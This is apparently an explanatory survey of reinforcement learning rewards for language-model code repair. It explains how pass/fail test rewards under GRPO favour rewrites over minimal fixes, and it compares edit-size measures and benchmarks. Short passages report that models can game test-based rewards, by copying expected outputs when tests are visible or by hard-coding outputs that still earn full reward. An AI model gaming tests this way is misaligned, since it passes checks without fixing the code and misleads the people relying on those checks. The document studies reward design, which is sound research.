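# Pass/fail rewards and richer rewards in reinforcement learning for code repair

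## Code repair as a reinforcement learning task

Automated program repair is the branch of software engineering that uses computers to correct faults in existing code. Much recent work on it uses large language models, which read the faulty code and write a corrected version. Reinforcement learning can make such a model better at repair. The model attempts many repairs, an automatic check scores each one, and training makes repairs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The check is usually a set of unit tests, short pieces of code that run the repaired program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected answers. A program that passes all the tests gets a reward of 1, and any other program gets 0. This pass/fail reward does not depend on how much of the original program the model discarded. In 2026, several research groups set out to measure how this affects a model's edits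 and to find something better to reward.

### The task

The model receives a specification, which describes in words what the code should do, and a program that does not meet it. It returns a corrected program. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability, and they call each sampled attempt a rollout. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a minimal prompt consisting of an instruction to act as a code fixer, the problem description, the buggy code and a request for the fixed code.

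The prompt leaves out the tests, mainly because a model with access to the expected outputs can learn to copy them into its answer, as Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *RLEF*. They showed their model the results of some public tests between attempts and used a private set to decide the reward. Researchers who evaluate repair without training a model often withhold the tests too, as *Code Summaries as Diagnostic Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2025) does.

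Training also needs a large supply of broken programs, and the easiest way to get them is to break working ones. For HumanEvalFix, a benchmark that Muennighoff and colleagues introduced in *OctoPack* (2023), people put a bug by hand into each of 164 short functions, in six programming languages. Ke and colleagues had the model plant the bugs itself in solutions to exercises from the programming site LeetCode, producing 10,242 buggy Python programs. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Failed Rollouts Still Teach*, made some of their bugs by mutating the syntax tree of a working program, and for other experiments used a model's own failed attempts at writing a function. Breaking a working program leaves most of the code around the bug correct and worth keeping, and the original can serve as a reference patch, a known correct repair.

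When repairing a single function, the policy normally outputs the whole function, including the lines it doesn't change. This would be impractical for a large repository, so the policy outputs a patch, a set of changes to particular files. *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) describes training an agent called DeepSWE in this way. The agent gets a description of an issue and a copy of the repository, and has up to 100 steps to run shell commands, search files and edit them before it submits. Tests then determine the reward. Some fail on the original code and should pass after the repair, while the rest already pass and must keep passing. The reward is 0 if any test fails or the test run takes longer than five minutes. With this reward as the only training signal, the agent's pass rate on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues,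 rose from about 23% to 42% over 200 training iterations.

Test-based rewards date back to systems such as CodeRL (2022) and RLTF (2023), which trained code-writing models on unit test results. RLEF extended the idea to conversations in which the model had up to three attempts. It gave a reward of +1 if the final program passed every test and −1 if it failed any, with a small penalty for a response without valid code. By 2026, such rewards appear to be the default. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the progress in code generation to a loop in which a model proposes code, the code is tested, and the model learns only whether it passed. Ke and colleagues write that most existing training for repair optimises correctness alone. Neither group gives a count, so this is the impression of people in the field, not a survey result.

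### One training step

The reward is a number that a training algorithm uses to update the model. Much of the recent work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for training on mathematics.

In each training step, the policy first writes several repairs of the same buggy program. The repairs differ because sampling is random. Ke and colleagues sampled eight per program. Each repair is then run against the tests and receives a reward of 1 or 0.

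Suppose three of the eight pass. The mean reward of the group is then 0.375, and subtracting it leaves 0.625 for each program that passed and −0.375 for each that failed. The standard deviation of the eight rewards is about 0.484. Dividing by it gives +1.29 for a pass and −0.77 for a failure. These are the advantages, and the general formula for rollout i in a group of n is

```
A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, ..., R_n)) / std(R_1, ..., R_n)
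```

where R_i is the rollout's reward. An advantage is thus a rollout's distance above or below its own group's average, in standard deviations. A pass counts for more the rarer it is: had only one of the eight programs passed, its advantage would have been 2.65. The formula also cancels any fixed offset or scale in the reward, so paying +1 and −1 produces the same advantages as paying 1 and 0.

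The last step, the update, adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens (words or fragments of words) of a rollout with a positive advantage become more probable and those of a rollout with a negative advantage become less probable. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, whether it is in a line the model changed or one it copied. Two limits restrain how far the policy moves. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has changed by a set fraction, 20% in Ke and colleagues' runs, and a small penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO modifies and that Gehring and colleagues used, trains a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, so it doesn't need the second network.

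But if all the rollouts in a GRPO group pass, or all fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward has no effect on the update. Zhou and colleagues found this in 78% to 98% of GRPO updates when they used four rollouts per group to train models to repair functions from HumanEval+, a benchmark of short Python exercises with extended tests. Jain reports a similar problem with repositories. DeepSWE's recipe brought only limited gains on two other collections of training tasks, and on many of those tasks no rollout succeeded.

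Giving every token the same advantage can also cause problems. An agent may find a correct patch by chance and then keep making pointless changes until it runs out of steps. If the tests still pass, training reinforces those changes along with the patch. DeepSWE's training therefore ignores any rollout that hits a limit on length, steps or time. When the team trained a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model without this filter, the reward collapsed. DeepSWE's version of GRPO also doesn't divide by the standard deviation because, according to the team, doing so makes easy and hard tasks count unequally.

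### Counting edits

None of this arithmetic involves the size of a repair. To measure that, one has to compare two texts, and programmers already have a standard tool for it, the line diff. Here is a diff for a three-line program that should add up a list but overwrites the total each time:

```
 total = 0
 for x in xs:
-    total = x
+    total += x
```

The minus sign marks a line that the repair removes, and the plus sign marks a line that it adds. The unmarked lines don't change.

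Levenshtein distance measures the difference between two sequences as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that converts one into the other. In the example it is 1, because the repair substitutes one line for another, even though the diff marks two lines. The definition uses the smallest number because one can convert any program into any other by deleting all of it and typing in the new one. The proportion of the program that changes depends on whether a researcher counts lines, tokens or characters. The repair above changes one line in three but only one token in eleven.

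### A worked example: closest_integer

In an appendix, Ke and colleagues illustrate the difference between a fix and a rewrite with closest_integer, a function from HumanEval, the set of Python exercises that HumanEvalFix builds on. The function takes a number written as a string and returns the nearest integer, rounding halves away from zero. Under the specification, available in full in Artificial Analysis' *HumanEval Question 99*, 14.5 gives 15 and −14.5 gives −15. Python's built-in round function gives the wrong answer for some halves because it rounds them to the nearest even number, so 14.5 becomes 14.

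The correct solution therefore treats halves separately. It strips trailing zeros from the string, so that 14.50 becomes 14.5, converts the string to a number, and checks whether its last two characters are ".5". If they are, it takes the ceiling of a positive number (the next integer up) and the floor of a negative one (the next integer down). Everything else goes to round. The buggy version has all of this machinery and gets one thing backwards:

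```
if num > 0:
    res = floor(num)
else:
    res = ceil(num)
```

The buggy code returns 14 for 14.5 and −14 for −14.5. Swapping floor and ceil repairs it by changing one word on each of two lines. A model that Ke and colleagues had trained with a penalty on large edits made only that change.

The model they had trained on a pass/fail reward discarded the string handling and wrote a new function. At its centre are two comparisons, with a call to round for whatever is left over:

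```
if num - math.floor(num) == 0.5:
    return math.ceil(num)
elif math.ceil(num) - num == 0.5:
    return math.floor(num)
```

The buggy function has 16 lines, not counting blank lines and comments. Its line-level Levenshtein distance is 2 to the two-line fix and 14 to the rewrite.

It is also wrong for negative halves. For 14.5, the floor is 14 and the difference is 0.5, so the first condition holds and the function correctly returns the ceiling, 15. For −14.5, the floor is −15, because floor rounds down, and the difference is again 0.5. The function therefore returns the ceiling, −14, when the right answer is −15. The second branch looks like an attempt to handle negative halves, but it never runs for them, because a number midway between two integers is 0.5 from both and so always meets the first condition.

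Ke and colleagues say that the rewrite introduced additional errors, which is a little harsh, because the buggy function also returned −14 for −14.5. The rewrite fixed the bug for positive inputs and left it in place for negative ones. They also object to its use of floating-point comparison, but binary floating point stores halves exactly, so the comparison could give a wrong result only on unusual inputs such as 14.49999999999999999999, which becomes 14.5 on conversion.

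The rewrite does mishandle negative halves, but their remaining complaint, that it does not account for empty strings, does not hold up. The original has a branch that returns 0 for an empty string, but the program can never reach it. It calls float(value) before testing the string's length, and Python raises an error when converting an empty string to a number. The buggy function, the correct one and the rewrite all crash on that input.

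It is also enough to fail the tests. HumanEval's tests for this function, in a copy on Hugging Face, include one that expects −16 for −15.5, and the rewrite returns −15. This program would have earned a reward of 0 during training. But closest_integer was not among the training tasks, which came from LeetCode; Ke and colleagues used HumanEvalFix only for evaluation. So the example shows a habit of the trained policy, in a single case that they chose to print. It does not show a rewrite being rewarded during training, and it cannot settle whether the reward produced the habit.

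## Why a pass/fail reward does not separate a fix from a rewrite

The closest_integer example leaves open whether the reward produced the model's habit of rewriting. The formula for the reward gives one reason to suspect it. Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, write it as

```
r = T(Ĉ)
```

where Ĉ is the program the model returns and T is its test result, 1 or 0. The buggy program does not appear in the formula, so the reward cannot depend on how much of it survives.

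A pass/fail reward gives every program that passes the tests the same score. As *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) points out, these programs include a minimal fix, a completely regenerated solution and a program with the expected outputs hard-coded. The tests do protect some existing behaviour, because a rewrite that breaks something they cover will fail. The reward also doesn't distinguish between failures. If a program has two bugs, a model that repairs one of them gets 0, the same as a model that repairs neither.

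### A group of eight

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at one buggy program. One is a small fix that passes, four are rewrites that pass, and three fail. This is an illustration, not data from an experiment. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.484, which gives these advantages:

| Rollouts | Reward | Advantage of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 small fix that passes | 1 | +0.77 | +0.77 |
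| 4 rewrites that pass | 1 | +0.77 | +3.10 |
| 3 failures | 0 | −1.29 | −3.87 |

Training reinforces the small fix as much as it reinforces each of the four passing rewrites, so the rewrites together receive four times as much reinforcement as the fix.

That comparison leaves out the three failures, which matter just as much. If all three were attempted fixes, the advantages add up to −3.10 for fixes and +3.10 for rewrites. If all three were rewrites, the totals are −0.77 for rewrites and +0.77 for the single fix, even though four of the five passing programs were rewrites. The two totals are always opposite because the advantages in a group sum to zero. Rewrites get a positive total only if their pass rate is higher than the group's. In the second case, they passed four times in seven, slightly below the group's five in eight.

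### Two routes to a passing program

Repair can be simplified to a choice between fixing the program in place and rewriting it. Real edits fall anywhere between these extremes, but the simplification is fairly close to how a model produces code. In a small fix, most tokens copy the original and already have a probability close to 1, so the training update hardly changes their probabilities. The update has more effect at the few points where more than one continuation was likely. The closest_integer rewrite departs from the original on its first line, which is `import math` instead of the function definition.

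Suppose that fixing in place passes 50% of the time, that rewriting passes 70% of the time, and that the model tries each route half the time. These numbers are again an illustration. The overall pass rate is 60%, and the standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.49. Over many attempts, the expected advantage of each route is its distance from the overall pass rate, divided by the standard deviation:

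```
fixing:     (0.5 − 0.6) / 0.49 = −0.20
rewriting:  (0.7 − 0.6) / 0.49 = +0.20
```

Training therefore makes rewriting more likely and fixing less likely. The shift slows as rewriting becomes more common. Once the model rewrites 90% of the time, the overall pass rate is 68% and the expected advantage of rewriting has dropped to +0.04, but it stays positive as long as rewriting passes more often than fixing. At that point, about 43% of groups of eight contain no fix, and GRPO can only reinforce what the policy samples. Researchers call this narrowing distribution sharpening, and *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) is an attempt to take GRPO beyond it.

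If fixes pass more often than rewrites, they have the higher average advantage, and the policy shifts towards fixing. A pass/fail reward favours whichever route passes more often, however small the margin, and adds nothing for keeping working code. If fixes pass 69% of the time and rewrites pass 70% of the time, it favours rewriting, even if most developers would accept the slightly lower pass rate to get a diff they can read.

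### Why rewriting might pass more often

To fix a program in place, a model has to find the bug and then correct it, whereas to rewrite the program it only has to write a correct function. Suppose a model finds the bug in 60% of its attempts and corrects it in 90% of those, so that fixing passes 54% of the time. Rewriting passes more often if the model can write the function from its description 65% of the time, but less often if it can do so only 45% of the time. Rewriting should therefore have the largest advantage on easy functions with well-hidden bugs.

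The usual training prompt contains the full specification, so a model can easily ignore the buggy code and write a new solution. Zhan and colleagues instructed the model to make minimal edits and not to generate a new solution from the problem description. But their prompt also included that description, and under a pass/fail reward, a new solution that passes gets the same reward as a minimal edit.

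The output format matters too. When a model returns a whole function, replacing a line takes about as much output as copying it. The closest_integer rewrite was shorter than the original. When a model returns a patch, a rewrite takes much more output than a small fix. Ke and colleagues suggest that patches naturally favour small edits in large files and projects, but they leave testing their method in that setting to future work.

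Models also get a lot of practice writing code from scratch. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* treats regeneration as a strength that models fall back on, but doesn't test whether it makes their repairs more likely to pass. Results from Zhan and colleagues allow a rough comparison. Before any repair training, Qwen3.5-4B passed 43% of problems from BigCodeBench and 42% from LiveCodeBench, two collections of Python tasks, when it wrote the code from scratch. It passed 37% when it repaired programs built on the same two collections. The 9-billion-parameter version passed 46% and 45% from scratch and 41% for repair. Starting from a nearly correct program did not obviously help either model. But the individual problems were different, and the repair test left out the bugs that most models found easy, so the comparison can't show that rewriting would have worked better on any given program.

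Another possible reason for the rewriting is that models reproduce published solutions from memory. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* tested this on 500 tasks by having models reword the correct solutions and then plant bugs in them. If models were reproducing the originals, their outputs should differ more from the reworded programs, and a smaller share of the lines they edited should be necessary. Instead, that share rose from 73% to about 76%. Memory may play a small part, but it doesn't explain most of the rewriting.

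### Edit size and passing in the data

Zhan and colleagues found that smaller edits were slightly more likely to pass the tests, the opposite of what we would expect if rewriting had a general advantage. They sampled 16 repairs of each training task from the 4B and 9B models before repair training. Within each task, they measured the correlation between passing the tests and making a smaller edit, counted in lines. The correlation averaged 0.13 across tasks for the 4B model and 0.14 for the 9B model.

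These correlations are weak. On a task where half the attempts pass, a correlation of 0.13 means that passing edits are, on average, about a quarter of a standard deviation smaller than failing ones. Still, the comparison is between attempts at the same task, so the result is not simply due to hard tasks needing larger edits.

An average like this could hide some tasks where rewriting works better and others where it works worse. Some large edits may also come from a model that can't find the bug and changes many lines to no purpose. Such failures would make large edits look bad even if deliberate rewrites did well. The set-up also favoured small fixes, since each planted bug was on a single line and the prompt asked for minimal edits. Rewriting might work better on a program whose approach is fundamentally wrong.

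Other evidence also suggests that unnecessary changes can make repairs fail. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* includes a manual inspection of failed repairs that contained some correct edits. In 39% of them, the model had fixed every planted bug but failed because it had introduced a new error. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) found that asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible made their edits smaller and raised the average pass rate by 2.3 percentage points. The instruction might have helped in other ways, such as by making models read the original more closely, and the bugs in that study needed only tiny repairs. Still, both results would be surprising if rewriting were generally the safer route. The 50% and 70% in the two-route calculation are possible, but nobody has shown that they are typical.

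### Selection and drift

In the two-route calculation, the policy moves towards rewriting because rewrites pass more often. Ke and colleagues explain their results in roughly this way, writing that the model makes large modifications to "hit" a correct solution and does not learn to fix errors precisely. This explanation requires large edits to pass more often than small ones, but they do not report pass rates for the two separately.

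The competing explanation is drift, in which the policy shifts toward fixes or rewrites by chance. If both pass equally often, each has an expected advantage of zero, so the reward does not consistently favor small or large edits. Suppose a group has four fixes and four rewrites, each with a 60% chance of passing. If three rewrites and two fixes pass, rewrites get a net advantage of +1.03 and fixes get −1.03, although neither approach is better. The next group may push the policy the other way, but the reward does not systematically reverse earlier shifts. One approach gets more passes than the other in about 72% of such groups, so the policy keeps moving.

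The penalty for moving away from the reference model pulls the policy back towards its original editing behaviour, but its weight was small in both studies, at 0.001 for Ke and colleagues and 0.005 for Zhan and colleagues. It also discourages any edit the reference model would not have made, whether small or large.

Random drift may enlarge edits more often than it shrinks them, partly because a repair has a minimum size but can grow a great deal. A policy that starts with fairly small edits therefore has more room to lengthen them than to shorten them. Larger edits could also be a by-product of selection for something useful. A model might learn to add checks for unusual inputs because they help on a few tasks, and then add them everywhere.

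The available evidence fits a mixture of selection and drift. When Zhan and colleagues trained the 4B model on a pass/fail reward, its average edit first grew and shrank with the pass rate, which looks like selection, then kept growing after the pass rate levelled off, which looks more like drift. They give both explanations, writing that the model learns to pass by editing more and that the reward raises pass rates without restraining unnecessary edits. Ke and colleagues saw edits grow in both Python and Verilog, a language for describing hardware. Chance alone would not reliably make edits grow in both, though two languages are a small sample.

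A more direct test would compare the pass rates of small and large edits to the same programs at several points during training. The correlations of 0.13 and 0.14 describe the models only before training, and the relationship could change as a model gets better at either small fixes or rewrites. A penalty on edit size would also help distinguish the accounts. It should prevent some correct repairs if rewrites really do pass more often, but very few if edits are merely drifting.

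### Groups in which every rollout gets the same reward

Both accounts depend on groups in which some rollouts pass and others fail, since the reward has no effect on the update in any other group. If all eight rollouts pass, seven might change one line while the eighth replaces the whole function, and training would not favour the seven. Yet a task that the model always solves would be a good place to teach it to edit less, because the rollouts are all correct and differ only in the quality of the edit.

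When all eight fail, training can't favour partial repairs over rewrites that repaired nothing.

The frequency of such groups depends on the pass rate. If each of n rollouts passes independently with probability p, the chance that they all get the same reward is

```
p^n + (1 − p)^n
```

In a group of eight attempts, the chance that all get the same reward is about 2% when the pass rate is 60%, 43% when it is 90%, and 85% when it is 98%. Real training sets mix tasks that a model nearly always solves with tasks that it nearly always fails, so these uniform groups can be common even when the average pass rate is moderate. In one of Zhan and colleagues' training runs, which used groups of six, about two-thirds of the groups were uniform.

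The model uses the same parameters for every task, so a habit it picks up from mixed groups can still change how it edits programs it already repairs reliably. Suppose rewriting helps on some difficult functions and the model begins to rewrite easy ones too. If those rewrites also pass, every advantage on the easy functions is zero, and the reward does not push the model back toward the one-line fix.

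## How rewriting is measured and what a smaller edit is worth

Researchers need to measure how much of an edit was unnecessary to detect when a model has started rewriting and to train it to stop. Several groups proposed such measures in 2026. The simplest compares the size of the edit with the length of the program. Others compare the edit with a known correct repair, and the most elaborate involves rerunning the tests to identify which edited lines the repair needed.

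### Edit cost and fix_p@k

Ke and colleagues take the line-level Levenshtein distance D between the buggy program X and the model's output Y, and divide it by the number of lines in X:

```
edit cost = D(X, Y) / |X|
```

In the closest_integer example, the two-line fix to the 16-line function counts as an edit of 2/16, or 0.125, and the rewrite counts as 14/16, or 0.875. The code is parsed and stripped of comments and redundant whitespace before counting, so a model isn't penalized for reformatting.

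A wrong program can have a low edit cost, so Ke and colleagues combine cost with correctness in a second measure, fix_p@k. An output succeeds if it passes all the tests and its edit cost is at most p times the reference repair's. Program length cancels out of that ratio, so with p = 1 the model may change as many lines as the reference does, and with p = 2 it may change twice as many. The closest_integer rewrite changed seven times as many, so it would fail at either setting even if it passed the tests. They also report p = 1.5, but when the reference changes a single line, that setting still allows only one changed line. That probably explains why their Python scores at p = 1 and p = 1.5 are within three points of each other.

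The k is the number of attempts. They sample n = 20 outputs per program, count the c that succeed, and estimate the chance that at least one of k attempts would succeed:

```
fix_p@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 5 of the 20 outputs succeed, fix_p@1 is 0.25 and fix_p@5 is about 0.81.

### Excess edit distance and added cognitive complexity

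Zhu and colleagues count tokens instead of lines and subtract the size of the edit that the bug required. They define d as the token-level Levenshtein distance between two programs, divided by the token count of the longer one. If C is the corrupted program, G the reference repair and M the model's output, then

```
excess edit distance = d(M, C) − d(G, C)
```

A value of zero means the model changed as much as the reference did. Zhu and colleagues also report added cognitive complexity, which is the model's cognitive complexity score minus the reference's. The score goes up with each loop or branch, and by more when one is nested inside another. They report this because even a short edit can add a branch that a reader has to think about.

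The three-line summing program from earlier shows how the measures differ. The reference repair, `total += x`, changes one of its 11 tokens. Suppose one model makes that change but also inserts two lines before the loop, `if xs is None:` and `xs = []`, while another model replaces the whole program with `total = sum(xs)`. Both models' repairs work, as does the reference repair.

| Repair | Edit cost | Excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity |
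|---|---|---|---|
| `total += x` | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| `total += x` and a check for None | 1.00 | 0.41 | +1 |
| `total = sum(xs)` | 1.00 | 0.64 | −1 |

The last version is the simplest of the three, and most Python programmers would write it if they were starting fresh, but it also has the largest excess edit distance. Edit cost and excess edit distance measure how much a program differs from the original, not how good the new code is.

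Zhu and colleagues rejected CodeBLEU, a common similarity score for generated code. In two examples they give, it gave a higher score to a repair that rewrote whole statements than to a smaller one that renamed some variables, because the renaming broke up more matching token sequences.

### Edit precision and bug recall

A distance can't tell us which of the changed lines mattered. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* gets at this by testing parts of the edit separately. Suppose a function should return the mean of the positive numbers in a list, and somebody has planted two bugs in it:

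```
def mean_positive(xs):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x >= 0:                 # should be x > 0
            total += x
            count += 1
    return total / (count + 1)     # should be total / count
```

A model corrects both lines and inserts a two-line check, `if count == 0:` and `return 0`, just before the final return. It has edited four lines in two blocks.

The scorer first matches each block to a planted bug. The first block is identical to the reference edit, so it needs no test. The second block covers the line with the second bug, so the scorer matches it to that bug. If a block doesn't overlap a bug, the scorer looks for a bug with the same neighbouring lines, and then for a reference edit that makes the same change elsewhere.

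Next, the scorer substitutes the model's second block for the reference edit for the second bug, keeps the reference edit for the other bug, and runs the tests. Mistakes elsewhere in the model's output therefore can't affect the result. The tests pass, and the scorer then tries shorter runs of consecutive lines from the block to find the shortest one that still passes. The corrected return statement passes by itself, so the model needed only one of the three lines.

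Edit precision is the number of necessary lines divided by the number of edited lines, here 2/4. Bug recall is the share of planted bugs that the model fixed, here 2/2. If the model had corrected the first line and changed nothing else, its precision would be 1 and its recall 0.5.

Some correct fixes take two lines where the reference takes one, and the benchmark makes an allowance for them. For each bug, a model can get credit for up to ε lines more than the reference edit contains:

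```
precision = (1 / edited lines) × Σ pass_i × min(needed_i, reference_i + ε)
```

The sum runs over the bugs, and pass_i is 1 if the model's block for bug i passes the tests and 0 otherwise. The benchmark sets ε to 2 for single-line bugs and to 1 for longer ones. A model that rewrites 30 lines to fix a one-line bug gets credit for at most three of them, so its precision is at most 0.1. But on a tiny program, the allowance can cover the entire rewrite. `total = sum(xs)` substitutes one line and deletes two, and the program needs all three edits to work, so the precision is 1.

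### Programs with a known small repair

Excess edit distance and edit precision both need a reference repair that is close to minimal. Developers' own patches often include unrelated changes, so both benchmarks introduce bugs into correct programs instead.

Zhu and colleagues corrupted the solutions to 400 BigCodeBench problems by applying rules to their syntax trees. The rules shift the end of a range by one, swap `<` for `<=`, flip True to False, and so on. They made one or two of these changes to each program and kept it only if it then failed its tests. The functions average about ten executable lines. Half of the repairs need a single-token edit, and none touches more than two lines.

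*Precise Debugging Benchmark* had language models write the bugs. A script chose the type of bug, which lines the model could change, and whether it should add, delete or modify a line. The script then combined up to four bugs in one program, at least three lines apart so that they were less likely to interact. For bugs spanning several lines, it tested partial repairs and discarded the bug if any passed, because otherwise the reference repair would include unnecessary lines.

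In a pilot of *Precise Debugging Benchmark* that used rule-based bugs, the best models scored at least 90% on both pass rate and precision, which left little room to compare them. Zhu and colleagues, however, found plenty of over-editing on very similar bugs. At least two differences between the studies could explain this. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* normally tells models to make minimal edits, whereas Zhu and colleagues' default prompt doesn't. The benchmark also allows two extra lines, so it doesn't penalize small additions.

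It also removed 1,838 of the 7,589 programs in its single-line set as too easy, because at least seven of nine models had repaired them with perfect precision and recall. Removing them makes over-editing look more common than it was in the full set, where the models' precision was 6 to 11 points higher, but it hardly changes the models' ranking.

Both benchmarks leave out bugs that need a large repair, so a large edit is nearly always avoidable on them. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* bases its bug types on a standard classification of software defects, but drops the category for faults that require a formal design change, because nobody can create one by editing a few lines of a finished program. Zhu and colleagues exclude refactoring and new features.

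It's also unclear how closely the planted bugs resemble real ones. In an appendix, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* reports that experts shown 100 of its programs mixed with 100 from another collection, DebugBench, could tell planted bugs from natural ones only 55% of the time, about as often as by guessing. But DebugBench's bugs are also synthetic, according to the same appendix, so the result shows only that the two sets of artificial bugs look alike.

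### Do people agree with the measures?

Zhu and colleagues showed three experienced developers 100 pairs of repairs. Both repairs in a pair fixed the same program and passed the tests, and the developers didn't know which models had written them. The majority judged the repair with the lower excess edit distance easier to review in 94.8% of decided pairs, and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. They favored the repair with less added cognitive complexity about 70% of the time.

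The question about faithfulness is close to a definition of edit distance, so the high agreement on it isn't surprising. The answers about ease of review are better evidence, since a longer edit could be easier to follow. The developers were acquaintances of the researchers, and they compared patches from a benchmark in which small repairs always exist.

In a separate check, one annotator examined 100 passing repairs with a high excess edit distance. Of these, 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes and 4 were unclear. Excluding the unclear cases, 82.3% had unnecessary edits. A high excess edit distance is therefore a good sign of over-editing across many repairs, but judging a single repair by it would be wrong about one time in six.

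For *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, experienced Python programmers rated patches from 1 to 5 on how targeted they were and how well they preserved the code's intent. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.72 with edit precision. In a manual inspection of repairs that fixed every bug but had imperfect precision, about two-thirds of the problems were changes to code that was already correct, made alongside the real fix, and only 7.8% were complete rewrites.

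There is less agreement on whether to count lines, tokens or characters. Ke and colleagues prefer lines because reviewers read diffs line by line, and because changing `a = b` to `a = c` alters one token in three but the whole meaning of the statement. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *PAFT*, found some evidence against counting lines. They asked three computer scientists to choose between two passing patches for each of 50 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects. Edit distance in characters predicted the choices well, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) between 0.84 and 0.95. The raw number of changed lines scored between 0.69 and 0.79, and did little better than chance on pairs chosen because the measures disagreed. But the instructions told annotators to prefer patches without unnecessary modifications, so their choices were bound to agree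 somewhat with any measure of edit size.

The choice of edit measure may not matter much for comparing training methods. When Ke and colleagues recalculated their Verilog results using tokens, the four versions of their 7-billion-parameter model ranked in the same order. Zhu and colleagues found correlations of about 0.91 between token distance and two alternatives, one based on lines and one on syntax trees.

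### Where the numbers mislead

Averaging edit size over passing repairs alone makes weak models look better than they are. A model that fixes only the ten easiest bugs out of 100, each with a one-token change, can get a perfect excess edit distance. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a model trained to imitate reference repairs passed only 46% of tasks with unfamiliar types of bug, against about 78% for the other trained models, yet it had the lowest excess edit distance. One remedy is to compare two models only on programs that both repaired, as Zhu and colleagues do when they test the effect of reasoning. The fix_p@k metric removes the bias by counting failed repairs against the model, but a low score can then mean either failed repairs or large edits, so it has to be read alongside the pass rate.

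Dividing an edit's size by program length hides how large the edit is. As Ke and colleagues point out, changing 1 line out of 3 counts the same as changing 10 out of 30, although the larger edit gives a reviewer ten times as many lines to check. Their fix_p@k has a similar problem, because p = 2 allows one extra line when the reference changes one line and ten extra lines when it changes ten.

Scoring against a single reference can also penalise a good repair. About one in six of the passing repairs that *Precise Debugging Benchmark* inspected had a bug recall below 1. In 70% of those cases, the model moved or restructured so much code that the scorer couldn't match its edits to the bugs. In another 20%, the bug had more than one minimal fix and the model chose a different one from the reference. A few models lost precision because they repaired a bug in the original solution that the benchmark's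 tests had missed.

The reference isn't always the smallest repair. The imitation-trained model changed fewer tokens than the reference in 21% of its correct repairs of unfamiliar bugs, which is why its average excess was slightly below zero.

### Review effort

The most common argument for small edits is that somebody has to read them. Yang and colleagues discuss a Defects4J bug in which a loop stops when it should only skip an option. The repair replaces `break` with `continue`. A model they had fine-tuned in the standard way made that change and also added a check for null or empty strings. The program passes its tests, but a reviewer has to work out how the check relates to the bug and whether any caller relied on the old behaviour.

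The argument is plausible, and the developers in Zhu and colleagues' study did find smaller repairs easier to review. But none of these studies timed a review or counted the faults that reviewers missed, so we don't know how much time reviewers save with the patches they prefer.

### Regressions that the tests miss

Unnecessary changes can also break something that the tests don't cover. Program repair researchers have worried about weak tests since long before language models, and they call a patch "plausible" if it passes the tests but hasn't been shown to be correct. According to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020), few evaluations checked for correctness until Smith and colleagues studied the problem in 2015. That same year, Qi and colleagues found that an overwhelming majority of the plausible patches from three early repair systems,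 GenProg, RSRepair and AE, were wrong. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) reports that accepted patches had introduced security vulnerabilities, caused memory leaks and removed core functionality.

Language models do better, but the problem remains. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined patches from three repair agents that SWE-bench Verified had counted as correct. The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the issue. When Wang and colleagues ran all of a repository's tests, 7.8% of the patches failed. They then had a language model write new tests to compare each patch with the developers' fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently on some inputs. They inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand. Of these, 27.3% differed because they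 changed more behaviour than the developers' fix did, and 28.6% were certainly incorrect.

This supports the case for restraint only indirectly, because a patch can change a lot of behaviour in very few lines. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* makes a more direct comparison. It took 216 repairs that had passed the benchmark's tests but differed from the reference, and submitted them to LeetCode, which has a larger set of hidden tests. LeetCode rejected four, with a mean precision of 0.25, against 0.45 for the accepted repairs. We would expect a difference in this direction if large edits hide regressions, but four cases can't establish that they do, and a rejection rate below 2% suggests that such regressions are rare in short functions with thorough tests.

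Real projects often have weaker tests. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged performance fixes written by coding agents and found that nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs its tests never reached. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran a static analysis tool on the code before and after each of 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. The average number of new quality issues per fix ranged from 0.5 for one agent to 8.3 for another, but agents that changed more code introduced more issues, and most of the difference disappeared after dividing by the number of lines changed. Most of the issues were maintainability problems, such as duplicated strings and overly complex functions. The study did not include human-written fixes for comparison.

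*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) does have a human baseline, and its results are more reassuring. It followed 26,283 merged pull requests (proposed code changes) for 90 days. Developers reverted Codex's changes about half as often as human ones and Devin's about 1.3 times as often, while the rates for the other three agents were statistically no different from the human rate. We might expect more reverts if agents' editing habits were causing serious regressions on a large scale. But maintainers had already rejected the changes they disliked, and developers may repair a regression without reverting the change that caused it.

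### Decoding speed

Small edits can also speed up generation. Language models normally generate one token at a time, but with speculative decoding they can check several guessed tokens in a single step and keep those before the first wrong one. In code repair, the guesses can be copied from the buggy program, which takes little computation. They are correct until the model's output departs from the original.

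If each guess is right with probability R, and the system guesses K tokens at a time, the expected number of tokens per step is

```
(1 − R^(K+1)) / (1 − R)
```

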